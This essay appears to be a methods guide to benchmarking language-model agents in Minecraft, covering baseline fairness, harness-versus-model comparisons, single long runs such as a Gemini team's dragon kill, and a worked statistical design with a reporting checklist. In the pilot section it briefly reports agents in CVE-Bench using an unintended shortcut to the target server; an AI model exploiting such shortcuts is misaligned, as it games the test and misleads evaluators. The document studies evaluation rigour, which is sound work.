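| Voyager, copied from 2023 | GPT-4 | 21 ± 7 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |
| Voyager, run again | GPT-5-mini | 34 ± 10 (6/6) | 99 ± 36 (2/6) |
| ADAM, run again | GPT-5-mini | 52 ± 15 (3/3) | 74 ± 23 (3/3) |
| PSN | GPT-5-mini | 22 ± 5 (6/6) | 35 ± 16 (6/6) |
| Voyager, run again | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 60 ± 41 (4/6) | 94 (1/6) |
| ADAM, run again | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0/3 | 0/3 |
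| PSN | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 38 ± 9 (6/6) | 49 ± 18 (6/6) |

Comparing PSN with Voyager's published figures would have hidden PSN's advantage in making iron tools. PSN needed 22 iterations to make one, close to Voyager's published 21, but Voyager needed 34 when rerun with the same model as PSN. The rerun also supports the original result for diamonds, since Voyager made a diamond tool in a third of its runs both times.

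There is good evidence that PSN is a better harness than Voyager. Across both models, PSN made a diamond tool in all 12 runs and Voyager in 3 of 12. But Shi and colleagues copied the figures for ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT from 2023 and didn't run those agents with the newer models, so readers can't tell whether a plain loop with GPT-5-mini would still fail to make a wooden tool. Testing a plain loop matters more now than in 2023 because recent models need less help from their harness.

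Rerunning a baseline can also create a mismatch. Liu and colleagues ran Voyager with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 because they estimated that GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars per experiment. They gave Voyager three attempts at each of their 13 long-term planning tasks and gave their own agent eight. Their agent could also use 223 ready-made skills, while Voyager, by their count, starts with 18.

Across the 13 tasks, their agent succeeded in 72 of 104 attempts (69%) and Voyager in 24 of 39 (62%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. On the 11 combat tasks, their agent had the higher success rate on five, Voyager on three, and they tied on three. Their agent was usually faster, but the times cover only successful attempts. It also needed far fewer model calls, for example 10 against 67 to beat a zombie, because one call can start a skill that Voyager would have to write.

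Liu and colleagues also describe their agent's exploration as comparable to Voyager's with GPT-4, a version they didn't run. In their printed example, the agent found 37 types of item in 80 model calls. Voyager's published average is 63 types in 160 iterations, but Voyager writes a program in each iteration, while their agent chooses one from the library in each call. Because an iteration and a call involve different amounts of work, these figures can't support a claim that the agents perform equally.

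The mismatch is larger for STEVE, an agent by Zhao, Chai and colleagues that has no connection with the STEVE-1 agent described earlier. In their supplement, they state that their tool-making test uses the same settings as the method they compare it with, including the database of code. Their own tables show large differences:

| | Voyager | STEVE |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | 13-billion-parameter model trained on Minecraft |
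| View of the world | text data within 32 blocks | camera view to 256 blocks |
| Skills in the database | 172 | 210 |

STEVE's developers also trained its model on records of successful play from 5,000 simulations, while Voyager's model was not trained for the game. If STEVE does better, any of these differences could be the reason. A phrase such as "same settings" is useful only with a list of the settings.

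Zhao and colleagues also make what they call a loose comparison between STEVE and Video PreTraining, giving success rates of 19% and 12% respectively for making a diamond tool within ten minutes. In *JARVIS-1*, however, 12% is the rate for human players making a diamond pickaxe in ten minutes, and Video PreTraining's rate after 20 minutes is 2.5%. The 12% may be the human figure, mislabelled, or it may come from a different version or task. Anyone who copies a number should check it in the original paper.

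Li and colleagues, whose agents plan and act at the same time, don't compare their system with Voyager in the main experiments. They argue that fair comparisons between frameworks are hard because the designs and aims differ, and they treat ablations as the baselines. To test the skill library, they removed each skill's ability to obtain its own prerequisites. The full agent got a diamond in every run, in 6.2 minutes on average, while the ablated agent never even made a stone tool.

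This shows that their agent depends on the mechanism, but the ablated agent is a poor substitute for one designed to work without it. Voyager has no such mechanism and made stone tools in all three of its runs, though with a different model and under different conditions. People build the rest of a harness around its main component, so removing that component often leaves an agent that nobody would have designed. An ablation is good evidence of what a part contributes to one agent, but claiming that the agent is better than others still requires comparing it with a separate, competently built agent.

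### Model, harness or whole system

Much of the confusion in these comparisons comes from changing the model and the harness at once. A developer may want to know which model works better, which harness works better, or which complete system a user should choose, and each question needs different controls.

| Question | Keep the same | Let vary |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | harness, access, budget, worlds | model |
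| Which harness is better? | model, access, budget, worlds | harness |
| Which whole system is better? | access, budget, worlds | model and harness together |

Yi and colleagues compared models by running six of them in one harness, and Shi and colleagues compared harnesses by running PSN and Voyager with the same model. The comparison by Liu and colleagues is best understood as one between whole systems, since they aimed to play well with a cheap model. For that purpose, they could have set a dollar limit and let Voyager use whichever model did best within it.

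A result for one combination of model and harness may not hold for another. With GPT-5-mini, ADAM made a diamond tool in 3 of 3 runs and Voyager in 2 of 6. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, ADAM didn't get as far as an iron tool in any of 3 runs, while Voyager made one in 4 of 6. ADAM looks better than Voyager with the first model and worse with the second. Three runs are few, but the pattern is a good reason to test harnesses with at least two models and models with at least two harnesses, because a ranking that holds in every combination is much more trustworthy.

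A shared harness can also suit one model better than another. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a reasoning test outside Minecraft in which an agent has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. The ARC Prize organisation verified both scores, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard set-up.

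The standard set-up puts Fable ahead by 8.7 points, while Astra's adapted score is 21 points above Fable's standard one. The first comparison shows which model does better with the same set-up. The second is unfair to Fable unless its set-up is adapted too. To find out how well each model can do, the experimenter should let each side adapt the harness with the same time, money and access to information, then test both models on unseen tasks. It makes sense to report both the standard and the adapted results, because the difference shows how much a model's score depends on its harness.

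### Giving the baselines equal effort

Developers usually spend months improving their own agent and perhaps a few days setting up the baselines. This can produce a lead even if the underlying designs are equally good. Suppose either agent's true success rate depends on how its prompt is worded, with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points across wordings. A developer who tries ten wordings for their own agent and picks the best will reach about 55% on average. If they write only one prompt for the baseline, it will average 40%, so the difference in effort alone creates a 15-point gap.

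Researchers can make the comparison fairer by setting a development allowance before development ends and applying it to every agent. The allowance might be 20 prompt revisions, 50 trial runs and a fixed sum for model calls, all in the same development worlds. A new agent will usually have received more work before the allowance is set, and the report can at least state how much. The work on a baseline also includes adjusting its settings for a new model, since a prompt written for GPT-4 in 2023 may not suit a model from 2026.

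Before changing a published agent, the experimenter should run its original code under the original conditions and check whether it reproduces the published result. If it doesn't, the installation may be faulty, and a lead over that baseline is little evidence that the new agent is better. If the original model is no longer available, a similar one gives a rough check. Asking the baseline's developers to look over the set-up also helps, because they are likely to notice a missing option or a wrong version.

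If a baseline would have to be changed too much to run, it is better to leave it out and explain why than to report a poor score from a setup where it couldn't do well. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) compares ways for agents to learn reusable programs in several environments, but includes Voyager only in Crafter, a simple survival game. In its experiments, an agent can't return to the same state with its inventory and retry a skill, as Voyager normally does. In Crafter, the agent can still pursue the same aim across attempts. In the other environments, the goals change with every attempt, so Voyager's curriculum would prepare the agent for goals that no longer applied. Making Voyager work there would have required changing the benchmarks and made the comparison less faithful.

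### Simple programs and human players

A simple script is one of the easiest baselines to run and often one of the most informative. If it does as well as an agent, the language model has contributed little to the result. The libraries of Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both get a diamond in a little over six minutes on average, so an agent that uses either one and takes ten minutes is slower than the library alone.

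Boss fights also need a scripted baseline. Li and colleagues gave teams diamond armour, bows and arrows and had them fight the Ender Dragon. Teams of three agents never won, teams of five won 42% of the time, and teams of twenty always won, in 2.9 minutes on average. Their library has a function that puts on the best armour, equips a weapon and attacks a named creature, and it can go on to further targets of the same kind. A natural baseline is a script in which each character uses this function first on the crystals that heal the dragon and then on the dragon. If twenty such scripts also won every fight, the success would come from the equipment, the team size and the function. If they lost, that would be strong evidence that the models' decisions mattered.

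A scripted baseline should have the same access as the agent, including the same tools, starting items and limits. For an agent searching for diamonds under perception-grounded access, a good baseline would be a script that always tunnels at the depth where diamonds occur. Even a baseline that does nothing or acts at random is useful when an agent might complete the task by luck.

Human players show whether a task is possible within the budget and how far an agent falls short of human performance. But a person at a keyboard and an agent that calls functions are doing different tasks. Yi and colleagues removed most of this difference in their diamond test by limiting 30 people to the agent's own abilities. The people succeeded twice as often as DeepSeek (22 times against 11).

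One remaining difference was that the people saw their knowledge as a three-dimensional picture, while the model received it as records. People are good at noticing an unexplored passage in a picture, so some of their advantage may come from the display. Giving the same picture to a model that can interpret images would help show whether the display matters.

In the same test, DeepSeek with loaded-state access had eight more successes than the human players, but it knew where buried ore was and they didn't. Someone could easily mistake this advantage for better play. For a fair human baseline, the experimenter has to give people and agents the same knowledge, and report how experienced the players were, how much practice they had with the tools and whether the game paused while they thought.

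## What a single long run shows

Two very long Minecraft runs made headlines in autumn 2026. In one, a team of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon agents killed the Ender Dragon. In the other, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost its most valuable items to an explosion and then spent hours growing potatoes. Each run happened only once, without a baseline, and the two had little in common apart from the game, so they don't show that Gemini plays Minecraft better than GPT.

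### Twenty-seven hours to the dragon

Faldor and colleagues gave four agents the single objective of defeating the dragon, which they did after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. The game server's log recorded the win, so the result doesn't depend on the agents' own reports. A fifth agent, the Observer, which didn't play, checked the players' claims against the logs and looked for cheating but found none.

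Progress was uneven. The team had iron tools, diamonds and a lit Nether portal within two hours, and 15 pearls after five and a half. Bringing blaze powder home took more than six hours. One agent then threw two Eyes of Ender from different places, recorded each flight and calculated where the two lines crossed. That point was 43 metres from the portal room. The team opened the portal to the End after 13 hours and 17 minutes.

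The team spent the second half of the run trying to kill the dragon, which killed the players 69 times. About 21 hours in, one agent pointed out that the crystals kept restoring the dragon's health, and worked out that players could reach them by stacking dirt beside each pillar. The team then destroyed all ten crystals in 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

Published figures for the cost differ because they use different prices and count different parts of the session.

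| What the figure covers | Introductory price | Standard price |
|---|---|---|
| Four players, up to the win | $520 | $1,040 |
| Whole session, with the Observer and a further day of activity after the win | $810 | $1,620 |

All four figures are the researchers' estimates from Google's public price list, and they don't show what the run cost Google. Tom's Hardware put only the lowest in its headline. Up to the win, the players made roughly 24,000 model calls, which used 1.35 billion input tokens and 16 million output tokens, or about 56,000 in and fewer than 700 out per call. Of the input, 91% was already cached from earlier calls. Providers normally charge much less for cached text, so the same play would have cost far more without cache reuse.

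### GPT-6 Astra's lost chest

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran the other test independently of OpenAI and streamed it on Twitch. IT之家's *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that GPT-6 Astra built a semi-automatic farm for killing blazes and collected six blaze rods, then killed several Endermen for three pearls. Six rods yield enough powder for the twelve eyes that a portal frame holds, but each eye also needs a pearl, so the agent was nine pearls short. It put its rare items in a chest next to its bed, and a creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed both.

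Press reports differ on how long the run lasted. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, published on 16 September, gives 141 hours, as does IT之家. PCGURU's *Ráeresztették a GPT-6 Astrát a Minecraftra* (2026) gives 21 hours, and Zazoom's *GPT-6 Astra gioca a Minecraft per 121 ore ma perde tutto* (2026), which repeats a story from the Italian site Open, gives 121. Vals AI posted its own account on 15 September, but the parts PCGURU quotes don't include the run's length.

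The most credible figure is 141 hours. It comes from the earliest of the four reports, and IT之家 says that the agent took more than a hundred hours to gather the lost items, which rules out 21. The shorter figure may be a slip that left out the days, since 141 hours is five days and 21 hours. Using it would make the agent seem almost seven times as fast.

The accounts of the explosion also differ slightly. Tom's Hardware writes that the agent died, while one of Vals AI's posts says that the agent discovered the loss later, on a rainy day. A published server log would settle both points.

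The agent's behaviour after this attracted the most attention. It stopped exploring and fighting, grew potatoes for several hours and reminded itself never to leave important items in an unprotected chest. IT之家 describes this as frustration and concludes that the model has no effective strategy for recovering from setbacks. PCGURU tells the story as a joke about depression but warns readers that the model was not really depressed or traumatised.

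One episode can't establish a general tendency, and there are more ordinary explanations for this one. An agent that has lost its bed and supplies needs food, so farming is a reasonable way to start again. If the harness repeated the agent's warnings to itself in every prompt, they may also have kept it cautious long after the danger had passed. To test whether a loss causes the retreat, an experimenter could save the world just before the explosion and restart it many times, with the creeper in only half the runs. If the agents farmed for hours in both halves, the explosion wouldn't be the cause.

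### Why the runs don't rank the models

The next table sets out the differences between the two runs. A question mark means that neither IT之家 nor PCGURU gives the detail.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agents playing | four | one |
| Goal | defeat the dragon | ? |
| Interface | programs run through Mineflayer, with text in return | apparently images of the screen |
| Difficulty | Easy | ?, but not Peaceful |
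| World | random, with no scouting | ? |
| Clock | real time, including thinking | ?, though viewers watched live |
| Budget | no fixed limit given; about 24,000 model calls used | ?; probably 141 hours of play |
| Stopping rule | the dragon's death | ? |
| Outside influence | no human input during the run | viewers urged the agent on; ? whether it received their messages |

The entry for Astra's interface is an inference from a report that the agent confused sugar cane with creepers. Mineflayer gives the name of every block and creature, so an agent that used it would be less likely to make that mistake than one that works from images. The mistake would fit a model that uses a computer through a screen, mouse and keyboard.

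The interface alone could account for much of the difference in progress. Half of the Gemini agents' programs ran for more than 33.5 seconds, so a single model reply could make a character walk and dig for a long time. An agent that works from the screen may need a new decision after every few movements. The Gemini agents could also read the positions of ore behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase.

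Team size also mattered. When one Gemini agent drowned with all twelve Eyes of Ender, a teammate recovered them, but Astra was playing alone when it lost its chest. On the other hand, 141 hours would have given Astra more playing time than the four Gemini players' combined total of about 109 hours. Nobody can correct the result for these advantages, because they all changed at once.

The outcome also depends on the scoring rule. If an agent keeps credit for the best milestone it reached, as in Yi and colleagues' ladder, the explosion doesn't lower Astra's score. If the score depends on what the agent holds when the run stops, Astra loses credit for almost all its progress.

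A useful experiment would run four Gemini agents and four Astra agents with Mineflayer, then one of each playing from the screen, with repeated runs of each combination in the same worlds. If one model led in both set-ups, that would be good evidence that it plays better. The two published runs cover only two of these four combinations, once each, and they differ in both model and set-up.

### What one win proves

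The dragon run shows that a team of Gemini 4 Argon agents can finish Minecraft under the conditions that Faldor and colleagues describe. It is strong evidence of ability because the win required thousands of steps, many of which depended on earlier ones, and an agent acting at random would almost never complete them. A single success on an easy task, such as finding a cave, would be much weaker evidence.

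A single long run doesn't show how often the team would succeed. One win in one run is consistent with almost any success rate above 2.5%, by the exact method used earlier. Faldor and colleagues say that a single run cannot show how reliable the set-up is, and they add that this was the first launch they tried.

An invented example shows how much that detail is worth. Suppose a weak set-up wins 10% of its runs and a strong one 80%. A win on the only attempt is then eight times as likely with the strong set-up as with the weak one. If the researchers could instead launch up to ten times and publish any win, the weak set-up would give them one to publish with probability

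1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

and the strong one almost certainly would. The published win would be only about 1.5 times as likely with the strong set-up, so it would say little about which kind they had.

Even when papers report first launches, the published results are still selected, because laboratories have more reason to publish a first launch that wins than one that fails. Faldor and colleagues mention two other recent reports of dragon kills, both from community projects. In one, dated 15 September, a single agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won on Normal difficulty with 37 high-level Minecraft tools. In the other, an agent that combined a planner with a model that selects actions played a fixed speedrunning seed on Peaceful. Peaceful has no blazes, so this agent presumably didn't obtain its Eyes of Ender in the usual way. Counting published wins can't give a success rate, because the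 failures are left out.

These other wins also limit the claim to be first. Faldor and colleagues claim the first autonomous completion that used only the standard Mineflayer library, without scouted seeds or game-specific tools written by people. If those conditions are dropped, the Claude run has a good claim to be earlier. On the date given for the Claude win, Vals AI posted that Astra had gone further than any other AI system.

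The typical time to the dragon is just as uncertain. One run can't show how much times vary, and this run's 27 hours included at least one long delay that another run might avoid. After opening the portal to the End, the team took nearly eight hours to work out how to deal with the crystals. Another team might attack the crystals immediately and finish in 20 hours, or never think of it and not finish at all. Human times also vary widely, which suggests that one agent run's time is a poor guide to the next. The median time reported on HowLongToBeat for Minecraft's main story is 45 hours, while the speedrunning record on a random seed is under seven minutes.

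The world helped the team in at least one way. An agent found 55 blocks of lava in a village, which let the team make obsidian and light the Nether portal after 1 hour and 42 minutes. Starting far from lava would have delayed that step. But the world probably affected the whole run less than it affects a search for diamonds, because the team spent nearly 14 hours in the End, which is much the same in every world. Only runs on other seeds could confirm this.

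The server also restarted six times during the run, pausing the world for about 20 minutes in total. Each restart loaded a save that could be up to five minutes old, so it could erase a useful discovery or undo a death.

The run is one observation of how a team develops. It contains many smaller events that could be counted, but they are not independent. For instance, 22% of the 2,783 programs ended in an error. Nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, and all four later used a function with the fix, in 655 programs altogether. The 22% describes this run precisely, but the error rate could be quite different in another run if the team missed that quirk.

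### Fifty agents and no score

A single run can be useful even if it produces no win, loss or ranking. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes an experiment that the American start-up investor ran with Olam Labs, a company that builds environments for groups of agents. They put 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol into a survival world for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilization. The agents had Mineflayer-based tools, a directory of one another, private messages and a shared workspace for files. Nobody defined "thriving" or scored it.

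The agents cut down almost every tree near the starting point within 90 seconds. They exchanged about 5,900 messages, or 33 a minute. Ada, the agent at the top of the directory, became the leader, and others asked it for approval. Of the 34 deaths in the run, 22 came in the first 20 minutes. On later nights, the agents stayed in crowded shelters and rationed food using a ledger that another agent, Ines, kept. After the third night, Ada told the others to stop optional digging and distant scouting, and to wait in lit, closed shelters until they received short tasks.

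Adding a score afterwards would be misleading. The 50 agents died about 0.23 times per agent-hour (34 deaths in 150 agent-hours), while the Gemini team died about 5.6 times, or about 24 times as often. But the 50 agents hid in shelters for much of the run, whereas the Gemini agents were fighting blazes and a dragon.

The run is useful for generating hypotheses, such as that agents follow whoever comes first in a list. If all 50 agents had been equally likely to lead, the first would have had a 2% chance of ending up in charge, so even one run gives some support. But the researchers noticed the pattern after the fact, and they could have noticed many other coincidences instead. Ada's name would also come first in an alphabetical list. Shuffling the directory and the names separately in new runs would show whether position matters.

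A second hypothesis, which Y Combinator presents as an explanation, is that the deaths on the first night made the agents cautious. Dying did them little harm, since they respawned and lost only what they were carrying. Hunger is a rival explanation, because Ada cited the hungry workforce as the reason for the instruction to stop digging. Researchers could separate the two by running some worlds with no monsters on the first night and others with plenty of food, and measuring how far the agents travel from their shelters on later nights. They should choose that measure in advance and use new runs, because the run that suggested an explanation can't also test it.

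## A comparison worked through from design to report

The comparison and numbers in this section are invented, except where a source is named. A developer has built a memory module for their agent, which plays Minecraft by writing programs. The module saves notes on places the character has visited, such as a cave with exposed iron, and adds the relevant ones to later prompts.

The developer first writes down the claim to test: in one hour of game time on ordinary Minecraft maps, the agent collects more types of items and obtains a diamond in more runs with the module than without it.

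### The settings

- **Tasks:** one task is to collect as many item types as possible and the other is to get a diamond, both from an empty inventory.
- **Success:** a program reads the game state every 20 ticks and records the item types held so far, merging wood and colour variants, and whether the character has held a diamond.
- **Access:** the prompt, the model's queries and the tools all follow perception-grounded access, on Easy difficulty, with respawning and the normal loss of items at death.
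- **Budget:** each run lasts 72,000 ticks, the clock stops while the model thinks, and the agent doesn't know the limit.
- **Worlds:** development uses seeds 101 to 105 and the final test uses seeds 201 to 220, in Java version 1.21.1.
- **Baseline:** the same model and harness play without the module.

A memory module should also start empty in every run. Otherwise, on its second run in a world, the agent could walk straight to the diamond it found on its first. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists memory deletion among the things to report for any long-running system.

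### The pilot

Before the full experiment, the developer runs both versions on both tasks, twice in each of the five development worlds. These 40 runs cost $200. A run costs $4.60 on average without the module and $5.40 with it, because the notes make the prompts longer.

In the pilot, item counts from runs in the same world had a standard deviation of 15 types. That estimate comes from only ten pairs of runs, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 10 to 26.

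A pilot can reveal faults too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends looking closely at outliers, such as easy tasks that every agent fails. The researchers found a fault in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, because agents succeeded at one kind of attack every time. The agents had a shortcut to the server they were supposed to reach indirectly, and success rates fell by 10% after the researchers closed it.

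In the invented pilot, the limit on output length cuts off some of the agent's longest replies. The developer raises the limit for both versions and then freezes all the settings. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, likewise describes raising the limit once after development runs showed truncated output, making no further changes, and keeping any run that still hit the limit in the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to record each such change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results.

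The pilot runs don't count toward the final result, since the developer changed the agent after seeing them.

### Dividing $2,000

At an average of $5 a run, $2,000 buys 400 runs, or 200 for each version. The developer considers two designs for each version's 200 runs. One has ten tasks in ten worlds, with two runs of each task in each world, where the tasks are a random draw from a large pool that happens to include the diamond task. The other has the two tasks in the claim in twenty worlds, with five runs of each task in each world.

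To compare the designs, the developer scores a successful run as 100 and a failed one as 0. The developer assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 45 points between runs in the same world, and that the module's true advantage varies by 10 points between worlds and 15 between tasks. The variance formula for paired comparisons then gives the following figures.

| | 10 tasks × 10 worlds × 2 runs | 2 tasks × 20 worlds × 5 runs |
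|---|---|---|
| Diamond runs per version | 20 | 100 |
| Standard error of the module's effect on diamonds | 14.6 points | 6.7 points |
| Gain in diamonds with an 80% chance of detection | 41 points | 19 points |
| Standard error of the average effect over the whole pool of tasks | 7.3 points | no usable estimate |

The third row is a *power analysis*, which calculates how large an effect a design can detect. To be detectable, the gain has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recommend this step in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, after collecting 60,000 attempts at software tasks. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they counted.

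About 35% of the pilot's diamond runs succeeded. With ten tasks, the module would have to raise that rate to about 76% for a good chance of a significant result. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that, on one programming task, detecting the effect of a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and telling different agents apart takes 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

The ten-task design can support a claim that the module helps on tasks of the kind in the pool, but it provides very little evidence about diamonds. The two-task design can support claims about collecting and diamonds, but not about Minecraft tasks in general. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that more runs wouldn't change this, because they add no information about tasks outside the set. Even with unlimited runs, the ten-task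 design would have a standard error of 5.7 points for the pool. The two-task design is the right one here because the developer's claim names those two tasks.

Using 100 worlds with one run each would be more precise, as in the earlier example with fifty runs. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves the same rule for variants of a coding task. But here the standard error would fall only from 6.7 to 6.4 points, and the developer would have to check 80 more starting points and lose the repeats within each world.

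With more tasks, it can also help to divide the runs unevenly. In *JustRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, researchers first ran 42 tasks eight times each. They then gave four starting layouts to the 23 tasks with the most variable scores and one layout to each of the others. These 111 runs produced a steadier overall score than the 126 needed to run every task three times. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) cautions that dividing runs by variance requires an estimate of that variance from a pilot, past records or some other source named in advance.

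### Fixing the analysis in advance

The developer publishes a dated plan before the first full run. It names the number of item types as the main measure because the design can detect a gain of about 7 types, or 12% of the pilot's average of about 60. If the true standard deviation between runs is 26 rather than 15, the smallest detectable gain is 11 types. For diamonds, the smallest gain the design can reliably detect is more than half the baseline rate. Sensitivity is a legitimate reason to choose a measure, but choosing the one on which the module happened to do better in the pilot would favour the module.

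The plan also specifies a paired comparison by world, with a 95% interval from the 20 differences, and how to interpret it. If the whole interval is above zero, the module helps. If the whole interval is above 3 types, the gain is large enough to matter. If the interval includes zero, the result is unclear.

Yi and colleagues also committed to a rule for interpreting their results before testing how much of the advantage of loaded-state access came from tools alone. If the interval for that share lay strictly between 0 and 1, they would conclude that tools accounted for part of the advantage. If it excluded 0 but included 1, they would treat the result as consistent with tools accounting for all of the advantage, but not as proof. Under that rule, GLM's share of 98% didn't count as proof that tools accounted for all of it.

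The number of runs is also part of the plan. If the developer checked for significance five times during the runs and stopped at the first positive result, the chance of a false positive would rise from 5% to about 14%. To save money more safely, Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes continuing until the interval is narrower than a width set in advance or the budget runs out. In a comparison of two models on a set of programming problems, one reached the target width after the minimum of 30 complete rounds, while the other needed 67.

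The plan also follows the crash rule described earlier. The developer repeats a run if an outside fault ends it, but keeps a run that the agent breaks, along with whatever the agent had achieved. A ranking based only on finished runs would depend partly on which runs happened to finish, and unfinished runs can be common. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which tested many configurations of agents on four tasks, 42% of the configurations finished in some runs but not in others.

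### The results

| | Without module | With module | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item types collected (main measure) | 61.4 | 70.4 | +9.0 | +3.7 to +14.3 |
| Runs that reached a diamond | 34 of 100 | 42 of 100 | +8 points | −6 to +22 points |
| Runs repeated after an outside fault | 4 | 3 | | |
| Collecting runs the agent broke, kept | 0 | 3 | | |
| Average cost per run | $4.60 | $5.40 | +$0.80 | |

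The module raised the number of item types, and did so in 16 of the 20 worlds. The effect on diamonds is unclear because the interval includes both a small loss and a large gain. If the true gain is 8 points, an experiment would need about 110 worlds with five runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That would cost about $5,500 for the diamond task alone.

The crash rule made a small difference. In three collecting runs, the module's notes grew too large for the model's input and the program stopped, by which point the agent had collected 40 item types on average. Repeating those runs would probably have raised the module's lead from 9.0 to about 9.9 types, but only by hiding a fault that users of the module would encounter.

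The module also cost 17% more per run. For the same money, the baseline could have played for about 70 minutes and might have found some of the extra types. Running the baseline for 70 minutes and recording its count at both 60 and 70 minutes would show whether it does, and would add only ten minutes of play per run.

The results justify a conclusion of two sentences:

> Across 20 worlds not used in development, our agent collected 9.0 more item types in an hour of game time with the memory module than without it (95% interval 3.7 to 14.3), at 17% higher cost. We can't tell whether the module helps the agent reach diamonds, which it did in 42 of 100 runs with the module and 34 of 100 without it (difference +8 points, interval −6 to +22).

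They don't justify this one:

> Memory makes language-model agents better at Minecraft: they collect 15% more items and are 24% more likely to find diamonds.

The percentages are calculated correctly, but citing the 24% presents an unclear difference as a finding. The sentence also generalizes from one model, one harness and one memory design to all agents, and from two tasks to the whole game. Writing that memory doesn't help with diamonds would be just as wrong, because the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain.

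### The reporting sheet

Several published checklists cover what a report should contain, but none is specific to Minecraft. The International Network's guide excludes tests of agents and refers readers to four other documents, including the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, which is mainly for people who build benchmarks. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks, none met every item on reporting. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* for companies that test models for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Ortin's checklist is for software engineering.

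The closest match is the six-part minimum standard in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, which covers the model, the harness, how the environment resets, outcomes, repeated trials with their costs, and logs. *ETA* (2026), on agents that act in simulated environments, adds that each run should be linked to its seed, software versions and budget. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) adds a classification of failures.

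The sheet below differs from these lists in two main ways. It has a separate entry for access, divided as Yi and colleagues recommend, because a tool that reads the map can change a Minecraft score more than a better model does. It also requires the source of every baseline figure, since a baseline copied from an old paper may have used a different model. It leaves out credentials and effects on other people, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* includes. These matter little in a private game world but would matter on a public server.

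A report can leave an entry empty if it explains why. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through the three parts of Zhu and colleagues' checklist and names its lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

| Entry | What to write | Similar item in |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and plan | The claim, main measure and smallest gain that matters, with a link to the dated plan | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Model and harness | Exact model version, settings and dates of the runs; harness code version, prompts, and who wrote the helper routines | Ortin; *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* |
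| Game | Edition, version, difficulty, rule on death, starting inventory, permitted commands | *Agentic World Modeling* |
| Access | What the prompt, the model's queries and the tools can each read | Yi and colleagues |
| Budget | The limit, whether the clock pauses, and the average game time, real time, model calls and tokens used | *ETA*; Ortin |
| Seeds | Development and test seeds, the rule for choosing them, and any adjusted starting points | *ETA* |
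| Runs | Numbers of tasks, worlds and runs per world for each agent, and the rule for stopping | Ortin |
| Failures | Deaths, timeouts, runs the agent broke, and runs repeated after outside faults, for each agent | *Agentic World Modeling*; *ETA* |
| Intervals | The interval for each difference, how it was calculated, and whether it covers new worlds, new tasks or only new runs | Zhu and colleagues; McCaslin and colleagues |
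| Baselines | For each figure, whether the researchers ran the agent themselves or copied the number, with which model, and how much tuning it received | new |
| Cost | Money spent on the pilot and the full runs, with token counts and the date of the prices | Ortin |
| Logs | Where to find the full record of every run, the scoring program and the saved worlds | *Agentic World Modeling*; Zhu and colleagues |
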